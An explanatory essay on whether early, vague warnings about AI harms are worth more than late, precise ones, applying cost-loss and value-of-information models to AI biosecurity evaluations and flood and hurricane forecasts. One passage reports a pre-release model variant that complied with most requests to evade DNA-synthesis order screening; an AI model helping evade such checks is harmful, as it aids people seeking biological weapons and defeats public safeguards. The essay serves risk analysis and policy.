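# When an early, vague warning about AI is worth more than a late, precise one

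## Early and late warnings, and what makes a warning useful

A warning is information about a possible harm that reaches people before the harm occurs. Researchers, governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies now warn that advanced AI may help people build weapons or break into computer networks, or that humans may lose control of it. Some of these warnings are vague and come years ahead, while others concern one particular system and come weeks before its release. Which kind helps more depends largely on what the people who receive it can do in the time they have.

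In July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee about six months of research with biosecurity experts. It found that AI systems at the time could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed for a biological attack, but incompletely and unreliably. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described a "substantial risk" that systems would supply the rest in two to three years unless developers added safeguards. Suppose instead that evaluators test a finished model, due for release in three months, and find that it can already guide a novice through the steps that require this knowledge. The test result removes most of the doubt about the model's ability but leaves only three months to respond before release, whereas the forecast leaves years to respond and much doubt about whether to do so.

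Test results can come later still. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its first findings on October 30. OpenAI released the model on November 17. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the most consequential finding concerned requests for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. With its separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model refused only 2.1 percent of such requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The eighteen days between the first findings and the release were enough for this fix because OpenAI still controlled the model, but they would not have been enough to pass a law or improve the synthesis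 companies' checks.

### When a warning has value

Lead time and response time describe that difference. Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. Response time is the time between deciding to take a protective measure and the measure working. In the SecureBio case, the public could not misuse the model until its release, 18 days after the first findings, so the lead time was at least 18 days, and the response time was shorter.

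Accuracy alone does not make a warning useful. The meteorologist A. H. Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) separates a weather forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what later happens, from its value, which is the benefit decision-makers gain by using it. A perfectly accurate forecast has no value if the recipient would have done the same thing anyway, as when a company that already filters all biological requests learns that it ought to. It also has no value if the right action no longer works. A port that needs two days to move its ships gains little from a flawless cyclone forecast one day ahead, beyond whatever smaller measures it can take in that day. The value of a warning is therefore how much lower the expected total loss is when the decision-maker can act on the warning than when there is no warning.

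Earlier warnings are usually less precise. Millner and Heyen (2017), in *Valuing predictability*, point out that a forecasting model's errors compound over time, so long-range forecasts are almost always less reliable than short-range ones. Systems that detect the first cases of an outbreak can identify its time and place, but they leave little time to respond. For AI policy, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma".

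### Kinds of vagueness

"Vague" covers several different gaps in what a warning conveys, and a gap that ruins one response may not matter to another.

The most familiar doubt is about whether the harm will come at all. Anthropic faced it in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Rules the company had set in advance required stricter protections once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the new model crossed that threshold, but it switched the protections on because, as it later explained, it could "no longer confidently rule out" such help. The protections required moderately more computing and occasionally blocked a legitimate question, and Anthropic could remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. A company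 can take a measure like that without knowing whether the danger is real, but scrapping the model for good would have required stronger evidence. Doubt of this kind can also last a long time. In September 2026, more than three years after Amodei's testimony, Anthropic was still reporting possible support for weapons rather than an actual weapon. It had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

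Doubt about timing is different, and expert opinion does not always reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A government that had timed its defences for 2030 would have been about five years late. By contrast, a law requiring DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders works in any year it is in force. Its designers can be wrong about the date as long as they start early enough and accept the running costs in the meantime.

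OpenAI was similarly prepared when it issued a warning without a date. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025) said that OpenAI expected "upcoming" models to reach its High level, at which a model could give meaningful help to novices with basic training. ChatGPT agent, released the following month, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. But OpenAI had already put early versions of its safeguards on weaker models, including o3, and had used the experience to fix problems in its review process.

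A warning may also leave open what form the harm will take. Amodei's testimony focused on biology, but he suspected similar misuse in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains. Some of the protections on Claude Opus 4 would be of little use against a danger described so loosely. Anthropic trained the model's filters on harmful and harmless requests about a few classes of weapon, and built them to block a narrow range of content, so they would not stop a cyberattack. The company's security measures apply more broadly. More than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. These controls make the weights harder to steal, whatever the thief plans to do with them, but they don't prevent a paying customer from misusing the model.

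A warning can also be vague about size. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, which sets a minimum but no maximum. If screening DNA orders is worth its cost against an epidemic that kills 100,000, it is worth more against one that kills ten million, so uncertainty about the upper end cannot overturn the decision to screen. That uncertainty is a bigger problem for a health ministry buying vaccines or masks, because it has to decide how many to buy.

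The last kind of doubt is about how far to trust a test score or a forecast. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models, which do well on written biology tests, also help beginners in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, 5.2 percent of the group with AI completed all three core tasks (culturing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus), against 6.6 percent of the group without it, a difference well within chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict these figures. The median predictions were 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

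The trial suggests that the written tests exaggerated the danger, but it is also a shaky basis for reassurance. The trial team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes a positive but not statistically significant trend for the AI group across most of the smaller steps. Researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND went through the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that much of the failure came before any delicate handwork. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that of 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task, only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, but models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a result that was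 sound for mid-2025 may not apply to the models now on sale.

When the doubt is about the signal, it often makes sense to improve the signal. Repeating the trial with current models is reasonable whether or not the earlier result was right, but withholding a model from the public because of a written test score is reasonable only if the score reflects what people could do with the model.

### From a signal to a decision

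To weigh a doubtful signal, a decision-maker needs to know how often it is right and in which ways it is wrong. A classic record comes from Sergeant John Finley, who began issuing twice-daily tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the United States in March 1884. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the counts:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
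| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) |
| Finley forecast none | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct all-clears) |

A hit is an alarm followed by harm, a false alarm is one followed by no harm, and a miss is harm that comes without an alarm. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that were preceded by an alarm. For Finley's tornado forecasts, it was 28 of 51, or 55 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which an alarm was raised, which was 72 of 2,752, or 2.6 percent. The share of alarms that proved false was 72 percent. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* calls this the false alarm ratio and cautions against confusing it with the false-alarm rate. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. Finley claimed more than 95 percent, and a critic replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2 percent.

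Whether to act on an alarm also depends on costs. Let C be the cost of a protective measure, L the loss it would avert if the harm came, and p the probability of the harm. Protection averts an average loss of pL, so it is worthwhile when pL is greater than C. *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, by Regnier and Harr, gives this rule as "prepare if C < pL". Dividing by L gives the usual form, which is to protect if p exceeds C/L, the cost-loss ratio.

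*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example in which a hazard, such as a freezing day, occurs on average once in 30 days. It causes a loss of 1 to anyone without protection, and protection costs 0.1 per day. The probability of the hazard on any day (1/30) is lower than the cost-loss ratio (1/10), so without a forecast it is better not to protect. Over 30 days, never protecting costs 1 on average and always protecting costs 3. A perfect forecast would reduce the average cost to 0.1, for the single day that needs protection, so its value is 0.9.

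L counts only the loss that can be averted, which may be well below the total. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts estimated the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent if AI companies hardened their models against misuse and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would avert about two thirds of the expected loss, so L would include only that share.

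The probability p should take the alarm into account, and Bayes' rule supplies the way to do it. Write s for the probability of harm before any signal, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate. Then:

P(harm, given an alarm) = sH / (sH + (1 − s)F)

The numerator is the chance that the danger is real and the alarm goes off. The denominator is the chance that the alarm goes off for any reason. Before one of Finley's forecasts, the probability of a tornado was 51 in 2,803, or 1.8 percent. It rose to 28 percent after an alarm and fell to 0.9 percent after an all-clear.

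The forecasts had value only for people whose protection cost between these last two figures, 0.9 and 28 percent of the avertable loss, because only then did the forecasts change what a careful person would do. A farmer whose protection cost 10 percent should have protected after an alarm but not after an all-clear, even though 72 alarms in 100 were wrong. At 40 percent, even an alarm would not have justified protection. At 0.5 percent, the farmer should have protected every day, whatever Finley forecast.

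For a rare harm, the same calculation gives a lower probability. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent. An alarm as good as Finley's would raise that to about 6 percent. The experts treated news about AI capabilities as weaker evidence. Their median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team of virologists. So a test can measure a model's abilities precisely while the harm remains improbable. Action can still be justified if the loss it could avert is large enough relative to its cost.

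These formulas are hard to apply to AI in practice. Finley's rates come from 2,803 forecasts. Nobody has a comparable record for warnings of a first AI-assisted epidemic, so s, H and F have to come from judgement, and the virologists' test shows how wrong expert judgement can be. The rule also minimises average loss, which may be the wrong aim where one loss could be ruinous. In Stephenson's example, average losses are lowest at a false-alarm rate of 0.08, but extreme losses are lowest at 0.23, so someone mainly concerned with avoiding disaster should accept almost three times as many false alarms.

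The static rule also leaves out lead time. A 28 percent chance of a tornado in an hour and a 28 percent chance of one next week lead to the same decision if C and L are the same, but they seldom are. In Regnier and Harr's model of preparations for tropical cyclones, the cost of preparing rises as the lead time shrinks.

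## A worked comparison of the two kinds of warning

The rule "prepare if C < pL" covers one decision on one date. Comparing an early, vague warning with a late, precise one requires two dates, because the early and late responses differ in cost and in the share of the loss they avert. The simplest model for this comparison has one possible harm, one decision-maker and one full response at each date.

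### Two signals, two responses

Let p be the probability of harm, as estimated before any signal arrives. L now stands for the total loss if the harm occurs and nobody has responded. A full early response costs C and prevents a fraction a of that loss. A full late response costs D and prevents a fraction b, usually smaller than a because less time remains. The early signal has hit rate h and false-alarm rate f. The late signal is never wrong, but it arrives in time for the late response only with probability q.

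A decision-maker who has only the early signal, and responds whenever it sounds, faces four possible outcomes:

| | Danger is real | Case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, so respond | cost C + (1 − a)L, probability ph | cost C, probability (1 − p)f |
| Silence, so do nothing | cost L, probability p(1 − h) | cost 0, probability (1 − p)(1 − f) |

Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding the results gives the average cost with the signal. Doing nothing at all costs pL on average. The value of the signal is the difference between the two:

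V(early) = ph(aL − C) − (1 − p)fC

Each hit saves the averted loss minus the cost of responding, and each false alarm wastes that cost. Misses and correct silences add nothing because the decision-maker does what they would have done without the signal. Stephenson's formula for the average cost of acting on weather warnings gives the same expression when protection averts the whole loss (a = 1).

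The late signal produces no false alarms, so its value has only one term:

V(late) = qp(bL − D)

This holds as long as bL exceeds D, so that the late response is worth making. Otherwise the decision-maker should ignore the late signal, and its value is zero.

Both formulas measure savings against doing nothing, which is the right baseline only if a sensible person with no signal would do nothing. That requires paL to be below C and pbL to be below D. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* applies the same principle to weather forecasts, setting the baseline as the cheaper of always protecting and never protecting. If a blanket early response would be worthwhile anyway, the formulas credit the signals with savings the decision-maker could have had without them.

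### A running example

In an invented case, a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone will use AI to cause an epidemic costing $100 billion. It can act now by requiring DNA-synthesis companies to screen their orders and by improving disease surveillance. This costs $12 billion and averts 90 percent of the loss. Or it can take emergency measures at the last moment, which also cost $12 billion but avert only 30 percent of it.

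The early signal is a forecast that raises the alarm in 70 percent of real dangers (h = 0.7) and 20 percent of harmless cases (f = 0.2). The late signal is conclusive intelligence that a group is preparing an attack, and it always arrives in time (q = 1). The other values are p = 0.1, a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and, in billions of dollars, L = 100 and C = D = 12.

With no signal, the early response would avert 9 on average and the late response 3. Neither is worth 12, so the government does nothing and expects to lose 10.

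If 1,000 governments were in this position, the danger would be real for 100 of them. The forecast would give the alarm for 70 of those 100, and for 180 of the 900 that face no danger. Of the 250 alarms, 70 would be right, so an alarm raises the probability of harm from 10 to 28 percent, which happens to be the chance of a tornado after one of Finley's alarms. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 4 percent.

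A government that hears the alarm should respond, because responding averts 25.2 on average (28 percent of 90) and costs 12. The 70 governments with a real danger save 78 each (90 minus 12), or 5,460 in all. The 180 with a false alarm waste 12 each, or 2,160 in all. The net saving is 3,300, and dividing by 1,000 gives V(early) = 3.30.

The late signal reaches all 100 governments in danger and no others. Each saves 30 and pays 12, so the total net gain is 1,800 and V(late) = 1.80. The early signal is worth nearly twice as much, even though 72 percent of its alarms are false.

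The example even overstates the value of the late warning, since real late warnings about AI, such as tests of a finished model, rarely settle whether harm will follow.

A government with both signals does better still, because it can respond early after an alarm and otherwise rely on the late signal, which catches the 30 dangers in 1,000 that the forecast missed. That adds 540 across the 1,000 governments, or 0.54 each, for a total of 3.84 per government. This is less than 5.10, the sum of the two signals' separate values, because in 70 of the 100 real cases the government has already responded by the time the late signal arrives. At most 10 of the loss remains by then, which is too little to justify spending another 12.

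It could also wait for the intelligence before responding to the alarm. Waiting avoids responses to false alarms but leaves only the weaker response, so it saves 5.04 per alarm on average, compared with 13.20 for responding at once.

A decision-maker choosing what to fund needs to know how much each warning adds to the other, rather than what each is worth alone. The forecast adds 2.04 (3.84 minus 1.80) for a government that already has good intelligence, while the intelligence adds only 0.54 for one that already has the forecast.

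### What would reverse the result

The early signal wins in this example because of the numbers. Changing one of them at a time, and holding the rest fixed, gives the point at which the two signals are worth the same:

| Quantity | In the example | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loss averted by the late response (b) | 30% | 45% |
| Cost of the early response (C) | 12 | 18 |
| False-alarm rate of the early signal (f) | 20% | about 34% |
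| Hit rate of the early signal (h) | 70% | about 51% |
| Share of loss averted by the early response (a) | 90% | about 69% |
| Probability of harm before any signal (p) | 10% | about 6% |

The late signal would be better if the late response averted more than 45 percent of the loss, which is half of what the early response averts. The late response can be much less effective and still be the better choice because nobody ever carries it out needlessly. For a narrow fault like the one OpenAI fixed in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, b is probably high, and a vague warning a year earlier might have added little. For a danger that only a new law could reduce, b would be close to zero at such short notice.

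If the late response still costs 12, the break-even cost of the early response is 18. A government can therefore spend up to 50% more on the early response before the late signal becomes more valuable. Cost matters so much because the government incurs it after every alarm, true or false. In the example, it responds to 250 alarms in 1,000 cases, so each extra unit of cost lowers the value of the early signal by 0.25.

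The early forecast is worth more than intelligence that never errs until its false-alarm rate rises from 20 to about 34 percent. At that rate the two are worth the same, even though about 81 of every 100 alarms would be false and a critic who looked only at this record would probably call the forecast useless. The forecast would not become worthless until its false-alarm rate reached about 51 percent.

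In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median estimates imply that the two safeguards it asked about would together avert 68 percent of the expected loss. Setting a to 0.68, which is below its break-even value, and leaving the other invented numbers unchanged would make the early signal worth 1.76 and the late one 1.80. With these numbers, the early signal is worth more only if the early response works better than those experts expected the two safeguards to work.

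Small changes can also combine to make the late signal worth more. If the early response costs 15 and the late response averts 40 percent, the early signal is worth 2.55 and the late one 2.80, even though neither assumption has reached its break-even point. The break-even figures help show which assumptions matter, but they are not safety margins when several assumptions are wrong at once.

#### When the late signal may not arrive in time

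The comparison so far assumes that the late signal always arrives in time. If it does so in only half of cases (q = 0.5), its value halves to 0.90. To match the early signal, the late response would then have to avert 78 percent of the loss instead of 45 percent. If q is below 0.375, the late signal is worth less than the early one at this cost, even if the late response averts the whole loss.

A low q reduces a signal's value less than a low b does, provided that the government can tell when it is too late to act. It then avoids spending D on a response that cannot work. If the government cannot tell and responds anyway, it spends 12 every time but gets a working response only half the time. The signal's value then falls to 0.30, the same as for a signal that always arrives but allows a response averting only 15 percent.

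#### When the danger is likelier or rarer

The early signal's advantage also depends on how likely the harm seemed beforehand. If that probability was below about 6 percent, the late signal is worth more, because most early alarms come from harmless cases and the late signal never leads to a wasted response.

When p is above 13.3 percent (C divided by aL), doing nothing is no longer the right baseline. Suppose p is 20 percent. A blanket early response then costs 14 on average, including the loss it fails to avert, while doing nothing costs 20. The formula would value the early signal at 9.00, but the government could gain 6.00 of that by responding early without any signal. The signal's true value is the remaining 3.00, which comes from the cases where it is absent and the government avoids a response it would otherwise have made. The late signal is worth nothing here, because waiting for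 it costs 16.4 on average, more than a blanket early response.

The early signal is worth most, 5.20, at exactly 13.3 percent, where a government without it would be indifferent between responding and not. Richardson derives that weather forecasts in general are worth most at this point of indifference, where they provide a share of the value of perfect information equal to their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate. For the early signal, that share is one half.

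Catastrophic harms may be far rarer than 10 percent, and rarity puts heavy demands on an early signal. A condition that Stephenson derives for weather warnings can be adapted to this case. The early signal has positive value only if

h/f > [C/(aL − C)] × [(1 − p)/p]

In the running example, the right-hand side is about 1.4, so the signal must be more than about 1.4 times as likely to sound for a real danger as for a harmless case. The forecast passes easily with a ratio of 3.5. If the harm had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and everything else stayed the same, the required ratio would rise to about 154. With a hit rate of 70 percent, the false-alarm rate would then have to be below half a percent. But if the loss were also 100 times as large, the required ratio would fall to about 1.3, and the forecast would again pass easily.

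### The value of information

Much of the method behind these figures comes from economics and engineering. Engineers had measured the information in a message by its probability alone. Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, quotes a 1966 objection by the engineer Ronald Howard. By that measure, losing everything in the stock market is no more informative than having whale steak for dinner, if the two are equally likely. Howard argued that a theory of uncertainty must include the consequences of events as well as their probabilities.

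A signal's value is the average result of taking the best action for each message it could give, minus the result of the best action without the signal. This value is never negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the signal, and it cannot exceed the value of perfect information. In the running example, a perfect signal at the early date would be worth 7.80, so no forecast at that date could be worth more.

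Between these limits, some signals carry information but have no value. Marschak calls a signal useless if it is too weak to change the best action, and he shows that a whole range of signals can be useless, not just a single limiting case. As with Finley's forecasts, whether a signal is useless depends on the recipient's costs. Richardson measured this for five-day rain forecasts in the winter of 2001–02. Users whose cost-loss ratio was about 0.3 gained up to 40 percent of what perfect forecasts would have given them, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing.

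#### Blackwell's ordering

Even if the value of a signal depends on the user, one signal can still be better than another in general. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) counts one signal as more informative than another if, for every possible set of actions, a decision-maker with the first can achieve any pattern of average losses that is achievable with the second. This standard is demanding because the better signal must be at least as good for every user, whatever the costs and losses.

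An equivalent condition is easier to check. One signal is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. The late signal in the running example would meet this condition if it arrived early. A government that knew for certain whether the danger was real could spin a wheel that set off an alarm 70 percent of the time if the danger was real and 20 percent of the time if it was not. It would then have an exact copy of the vague forecast and could follow any plan based on it, so the precise signal can't be worth less to it than the vague one. Blackwell proved that the two conditions are equivalent when there are only two possible states of the world, such as danger and no danger. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved it again without restricting the number of outcomes a signal can have.

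When two signals can each only sound an alarm or stay silent, the better one must raise the probability at least as much after an alarm and lower it at least as much after silence. The vague forecast raises the probability from 10 percent to 28 percent after an alarm and lowers it to 4 percent after silence. A perfect signal moves it to 100 percent or 0, so it is the better signal.

With many pairs of imperfect signals, neither is better for everyone. Suppose a second forecast had the hit rate and false-alarm rate of Finley's tornado forecasts, 55 and 2.6 percent. Its alarm would raise the probability from 10 to about 70 percent, much further than the vague forecast's alarm would. But its silence would lower the probability only to 4.9 percent, while the vague forecast's silence would lower it to 4 percent. Someone who should respond whenever the probability is above 50 percent could use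 only the second forecast. Someone who should respond whenever it is above 4.5 percent could use only the vague one, because with the second they would have to respond whether or not it gave an alarm.

### Why the ordering does not settle early against late

Blackwell's definition compares two signals with the same set of actions available for both. An early and a late warning do not meet that condition. The government that receives the forecast can still choose the response that averts 90 percent of the loss, whereas the government that receives the intelligence can choose only the one that averts 30 percent. The running example gives four values once each signal is placed at each date:

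| | Received early | Received late |
|---|---|---|
| Vague signal | 3.30 | 0 |
| Precise signal | 7.80 | 1.80 |

Within each column, the precise signal is worth more, as Blackwell's ordering implies. Within each row, the early date is better, since a decision-maker who learns something early can always wait to use it. But the actual choice is between 3.30 and 1.80, which are in different rows and columns. No general theorem about informativeness determines which of these values is larger; that depends on costs, response times and error rates.

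The zero in the table means that a vague warning has no value when it arrives late, which makes it a useless signal in Marschak's sense. A 28 percent chance of harm justifies the early response, which requires a probability of only 13.3 percent, but not the late one, which requires 40 percent. As the date slips, the available response gets weaker and takes stronger evidence to justify, so a vague signal loses its value sooner than a precise one.

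*The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* caps what information is worth at the expected value of perfect information with undiminished flexibility, which is 7.80 in the table. The late signal provides perfect information but falls 6.00 short of that limit because flexibility has been lost, while the early signal leaves the full range of actions open but falls 4.50 short because of doubt.

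Marschak complained that statistical theory made no distinction between a sample that took an hour to collect and one that took a month. He showed that prompt perfect information is never worse than delayed perfect information, but that delayed information can be better when the prompt information is imperfect. For example, a detailed survey from two years ago may be more useful than a crude one taken today. Delay does harm in that example because the facts may have changed, whereas in the two-signal model the facts stay the same and the available actions get worse.

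More recent work does rank some streams of information over time. Renou and Venel (2024), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, compare a delayed source, which reveals nothing in the first of two periods and everything in the second, with an early source that is right 7 times in 12 from the start. The decision-maker makes the same kind of choice in both periods, and both count equally. The delayed source is better in every such problem. Suppose, for example, that someone has to guess which of two equally likely states is the true one. With the delayed source they are right half the time in the first period and always in the second, an average of 9 in 12, compared with 7 in 12 for the early source. By the same reasoning, if the early source were right more than 9 times in 12, neither source would be better in every problem.

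This result appears to favour waiting for precision only when the second period offers the same actions as the first. That holds for a shopkeeper who sets prices every week, since a poor choice in week one does not limit the choices in week two, but not for a government with one chance to prevent an epidemic. Renou and Venel point out that past decisions, such as investments, can limit later ones, and they extend their analysis to such cases.

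Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, look for a ranking of signal streams that holds in every problem, whatever else the decision-maker may know. They prove that one stream is better in this sense only if, at every date, it either contains everything the other has shown so far or has already settled the question. Neither an early, vague signal nor a late, precise one meets this condition, because the late stream has shown nothing at the early date and the early stream still leaves doubt at the late date. So there is always some problem in which the early signal is worth more and another in which the late one is. Having both is at least as good as having either, which is consistent with the 3.84 in the running example.

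One modest lesson for warnings is that a less informative signal can be the better one to receive first, even when only the order changes. Whitmeyer and Williams adapt an example by Eitan Greenshtein in which a decision-maker sees one signal, then either acts or pays a small fee to see another. One signal is correct three times in four and the other two times in three. Given the losses from error, the decision-maker picks "right" only if both signals point right, so the final choice is the same in either order. But the decision-maker pays the fee only after a first signal that points right, which the stronger signal does 65 percent of the time and the weaker one 60 percent. Seeing the weaker signal first therefore means paying the fee slightly less often.

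### What the model leaves out

The model allows only a full response or none. Real governments and companies can also take a limited measure that makes a later full response faster or cheaper, which would raise b or lower D. A vague warning too weak to justify spending 12 might well justify spending 1 on such a measure, so the formula for V(early) can understate the value of early warnings.

The comparison also assumes that false alarms don't affect how people respond to later alarms. In the example, 180 of 250 alarms are false, yet the government responds to each one in full. If false alarms made officials or the public less willing to respond, the government would respond to fewer alarms, and its responses would avert a smaller share of the loss. That would lower the value of the early signal but not of the late one.

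Richardson names two further limits of models of this type. The models express every consequence as a number, such as a sum of money, and they use only average cost, as the static rule does.

The comparison also assumes a single decision-maker, which fits AI badly. Suppose that a company must pay the 12 for the early response but would bear only 30 of the loss of 100, with the rest falling on the public. After an alarm, the early response would save the company 7.6 on average, less than its cost. After late intelligence, the late response would save it 9 but cost 12, so the company would not pay for either. Both signals are therefore worthless to the company, although they are worth 3.30 and 1.80 to society. The guarantee that more information never hurts also applies only to one person deciding alone. A published warning that a model can help make a weapon reaches people who might want to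 make one as well as people who could stop them.

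## How the time a response needs sets the best moment to warn

The two-signal model allows a warning on only two dates. Real forecasters can usually choose among many, and waiting makes a warning more accurate but leaves less time to act. Studies of floods and hurricanes suggest that the best lead time often falls between the longest and shortest available, and that it depends heavily on how long the response takes.

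### Flood warnings on the White Cart Water

The White Cart Water is a small river that often floods houses in southern Glasgow. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, calculated how much the residents would save with one to six hours' warning.

Without warnings, flood damage would average £394,695 a year. With only a few hours' notice, residents can't protect walls and floors, but they can move their possessions, and more time lets them move more kinds. Verkade and Werner assumed that residents would achieve only half of the possible savings, since some would not get the warning or would not act on it effectively. Under that assumption, one hour's perfect warning would avert £7,824 of damage a year, and three hours' warning only slightly more. Four hours' warning would avert £35,221 and five hours' £44,782, while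 a sixth hour would add nothing.

Real forecasts make mistakes, so Verkade and Werner ran a forecasting model over almost 11 years of records and counted its hits, misses and false alarms at each lead time. They then calculated the forecasts' relative economic value, which is the saving they produce as a share of what perfect forecasts would save:

relative economic value = [hits − r × (hits + false alarms)] / [floods × (1 − r)]

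Here r is the cost-loss ratio. Each hit averts one unit of loss, and every alarm, true or false, costs r. Perfect forecasts would raise one alarm per flood and no others, for a gain of 1 − r each time. The value is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that save nothing overall, and negative if responding to the alarms costs more than it saves.

For a household with a ratio of 0.5, the one-hour forecasts achieve 83 percent of the possible saving and the five-hour forecasts only 43 percent. But the possible saving is nearly six times as large at five hours. The last column of the table combines the two effects, using Verkade and Werner's figures:

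| Hours of warning | Loss averted per year by perfect warnings | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Net yearly saving if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £7,824 | 10 | 2 | 0 | about £3,300 |
| 2 | £10,055 | 10 | 4 | 2 | about £2,900 |
| 3 | £10,566 | 6 | 9 | 2 | about £1,400 |
| 4 | £35,221 | 7 | 7 | 2 | about £6,300 |
| 5 | £44,782 | 8 | 6 | 2 | about £9,600 |
| 6 | £44,782 | 6 | 9 | 3 | about £4,500 |

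Five hours' warning is worth about three times as much as one hour's, even though the five-hour forecasts missed 6 of 14 floods. Six hours' warning is worth less than half as much as five, because the forecasts are worse and residents can't save anything more with the extra hour.

Verkade and Werner found that the best lead time was five hours for users with cost-loss ratios up to about 0.8, and one hour for users with higher ratios. At a ratio of exactly 0.8, responding to the ten five-hour alarms costs as much as the eight hits save, so the five-hour forecasts save nothing overall. The one-hour forecasts produced no false alarms, so they save money at any ratio below 1. By the counts in the table, one hour becomes the better choice at a slightly lower ratio, about 0.75.

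This comparison keeps the ratio of cost to possible savings the same at every lead time, so a response that saves more also costs more. If a household's costs did not rise with lead time, longer warnings would look better. For example, a cost equal to 90 percent of what one hour's warning can save is only 16 percent of what five hours' warning can save.

The results are based on only 12 to 15 floods, depending on the lead time. The five-hour forecasts caught more floods than the three-hour ones, probably by chance. If the five-hour forecasts had done only as well as the four-hour ones, five hours would still have been the best lead time at a ratio of 0.5, because residents can save more in five hours than in four.

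A more serious problem is that Verkade and Werner gave the model the rain that actually fell. Water takes only about three hours to run through this catchment, so a real forecaster working five hours ahead has to predict some of the rain. Real forecasts would probably be less accurate than the table shows, and the best lead time could be shorter than five hours. The study also counts only damage to property, not deaths or injuries.

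Forecasts that give a probability are more useful than a yes or no, because each user can decide how much doubt to accept. At three hours, the yes-or-no forecasts caught 6 of 15 floods. A household that responded whenever the probability reached 10 percent would have been ready for all 15, but would also have responded to 17 false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, it would save about £8,300 a year, compared with £3,700 from the yes-or-no forecasts. With a ratio of 0.5, it would lose money by responding at 10 percent and would do better to wait for a probability of at least 50 percent.

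#### When the response gets faster

A faster response should move the best moment to warn closer to the flood. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* (Bischiniotis, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2019) tested this with forecasts for a stretch of the Victoria Nile in Uganda and an imaginary settlement that workers protect with a ring of sandbags. The workers needed about four days to enclose the settlement against a small flood and seven days against a medium one. The best lead times were almost the same, at four to five days and seven days respectively. When the modelled workers could place any number of sandbags in a day, the best lead time fell to one day, when the forecasts were most accurate.

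Big floods needed a higher wall, and the budget covered at most 30 percent of the settlement, so even a good forecast one day ahead had little value. With unlimited money but the original building speed, warnings of big floods became more valuable the earlier they came, up to 14 days ahead, the longest lead time in the study. Forecasts that early caught only 4 of 12 floods, but they were still valuable because the workers needed the time and doing nothing was very costly.

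The case is idealised. It includes at most 21 floods of any size, and Bischiniotis and colleagues set the water levels that counted as floods unrealistically low to get that many. It is better evidence of how the trade-off works than of how many days ahead to warn in Uganda.

### Hurricanes and the cost of a slow evacuation

Coastal officials often have to decide on an evacuation 48 to 72 hours before a hurricane could arrive, when its path is still in doubt. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, used a model of storm movement based on past Atlantic hurricanes to estimate the rate of false alarms. If officials accept no more than a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes, at least 76 percent of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90 percent will be.

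These percentages are shares of all evacuations, so they are false alarm ratios rather than false-alarm rates. Even the lowest figure means about three unnecessary evacuations for each necessary one. When evacuation is slow and officials tolerate few misses, a long run of false alarms is unavoidable, so it is poor evidence that they are too cautious. Evacuating can still be the right policy on average if it costs less than about a quarter of the loss it would avert in a strike.

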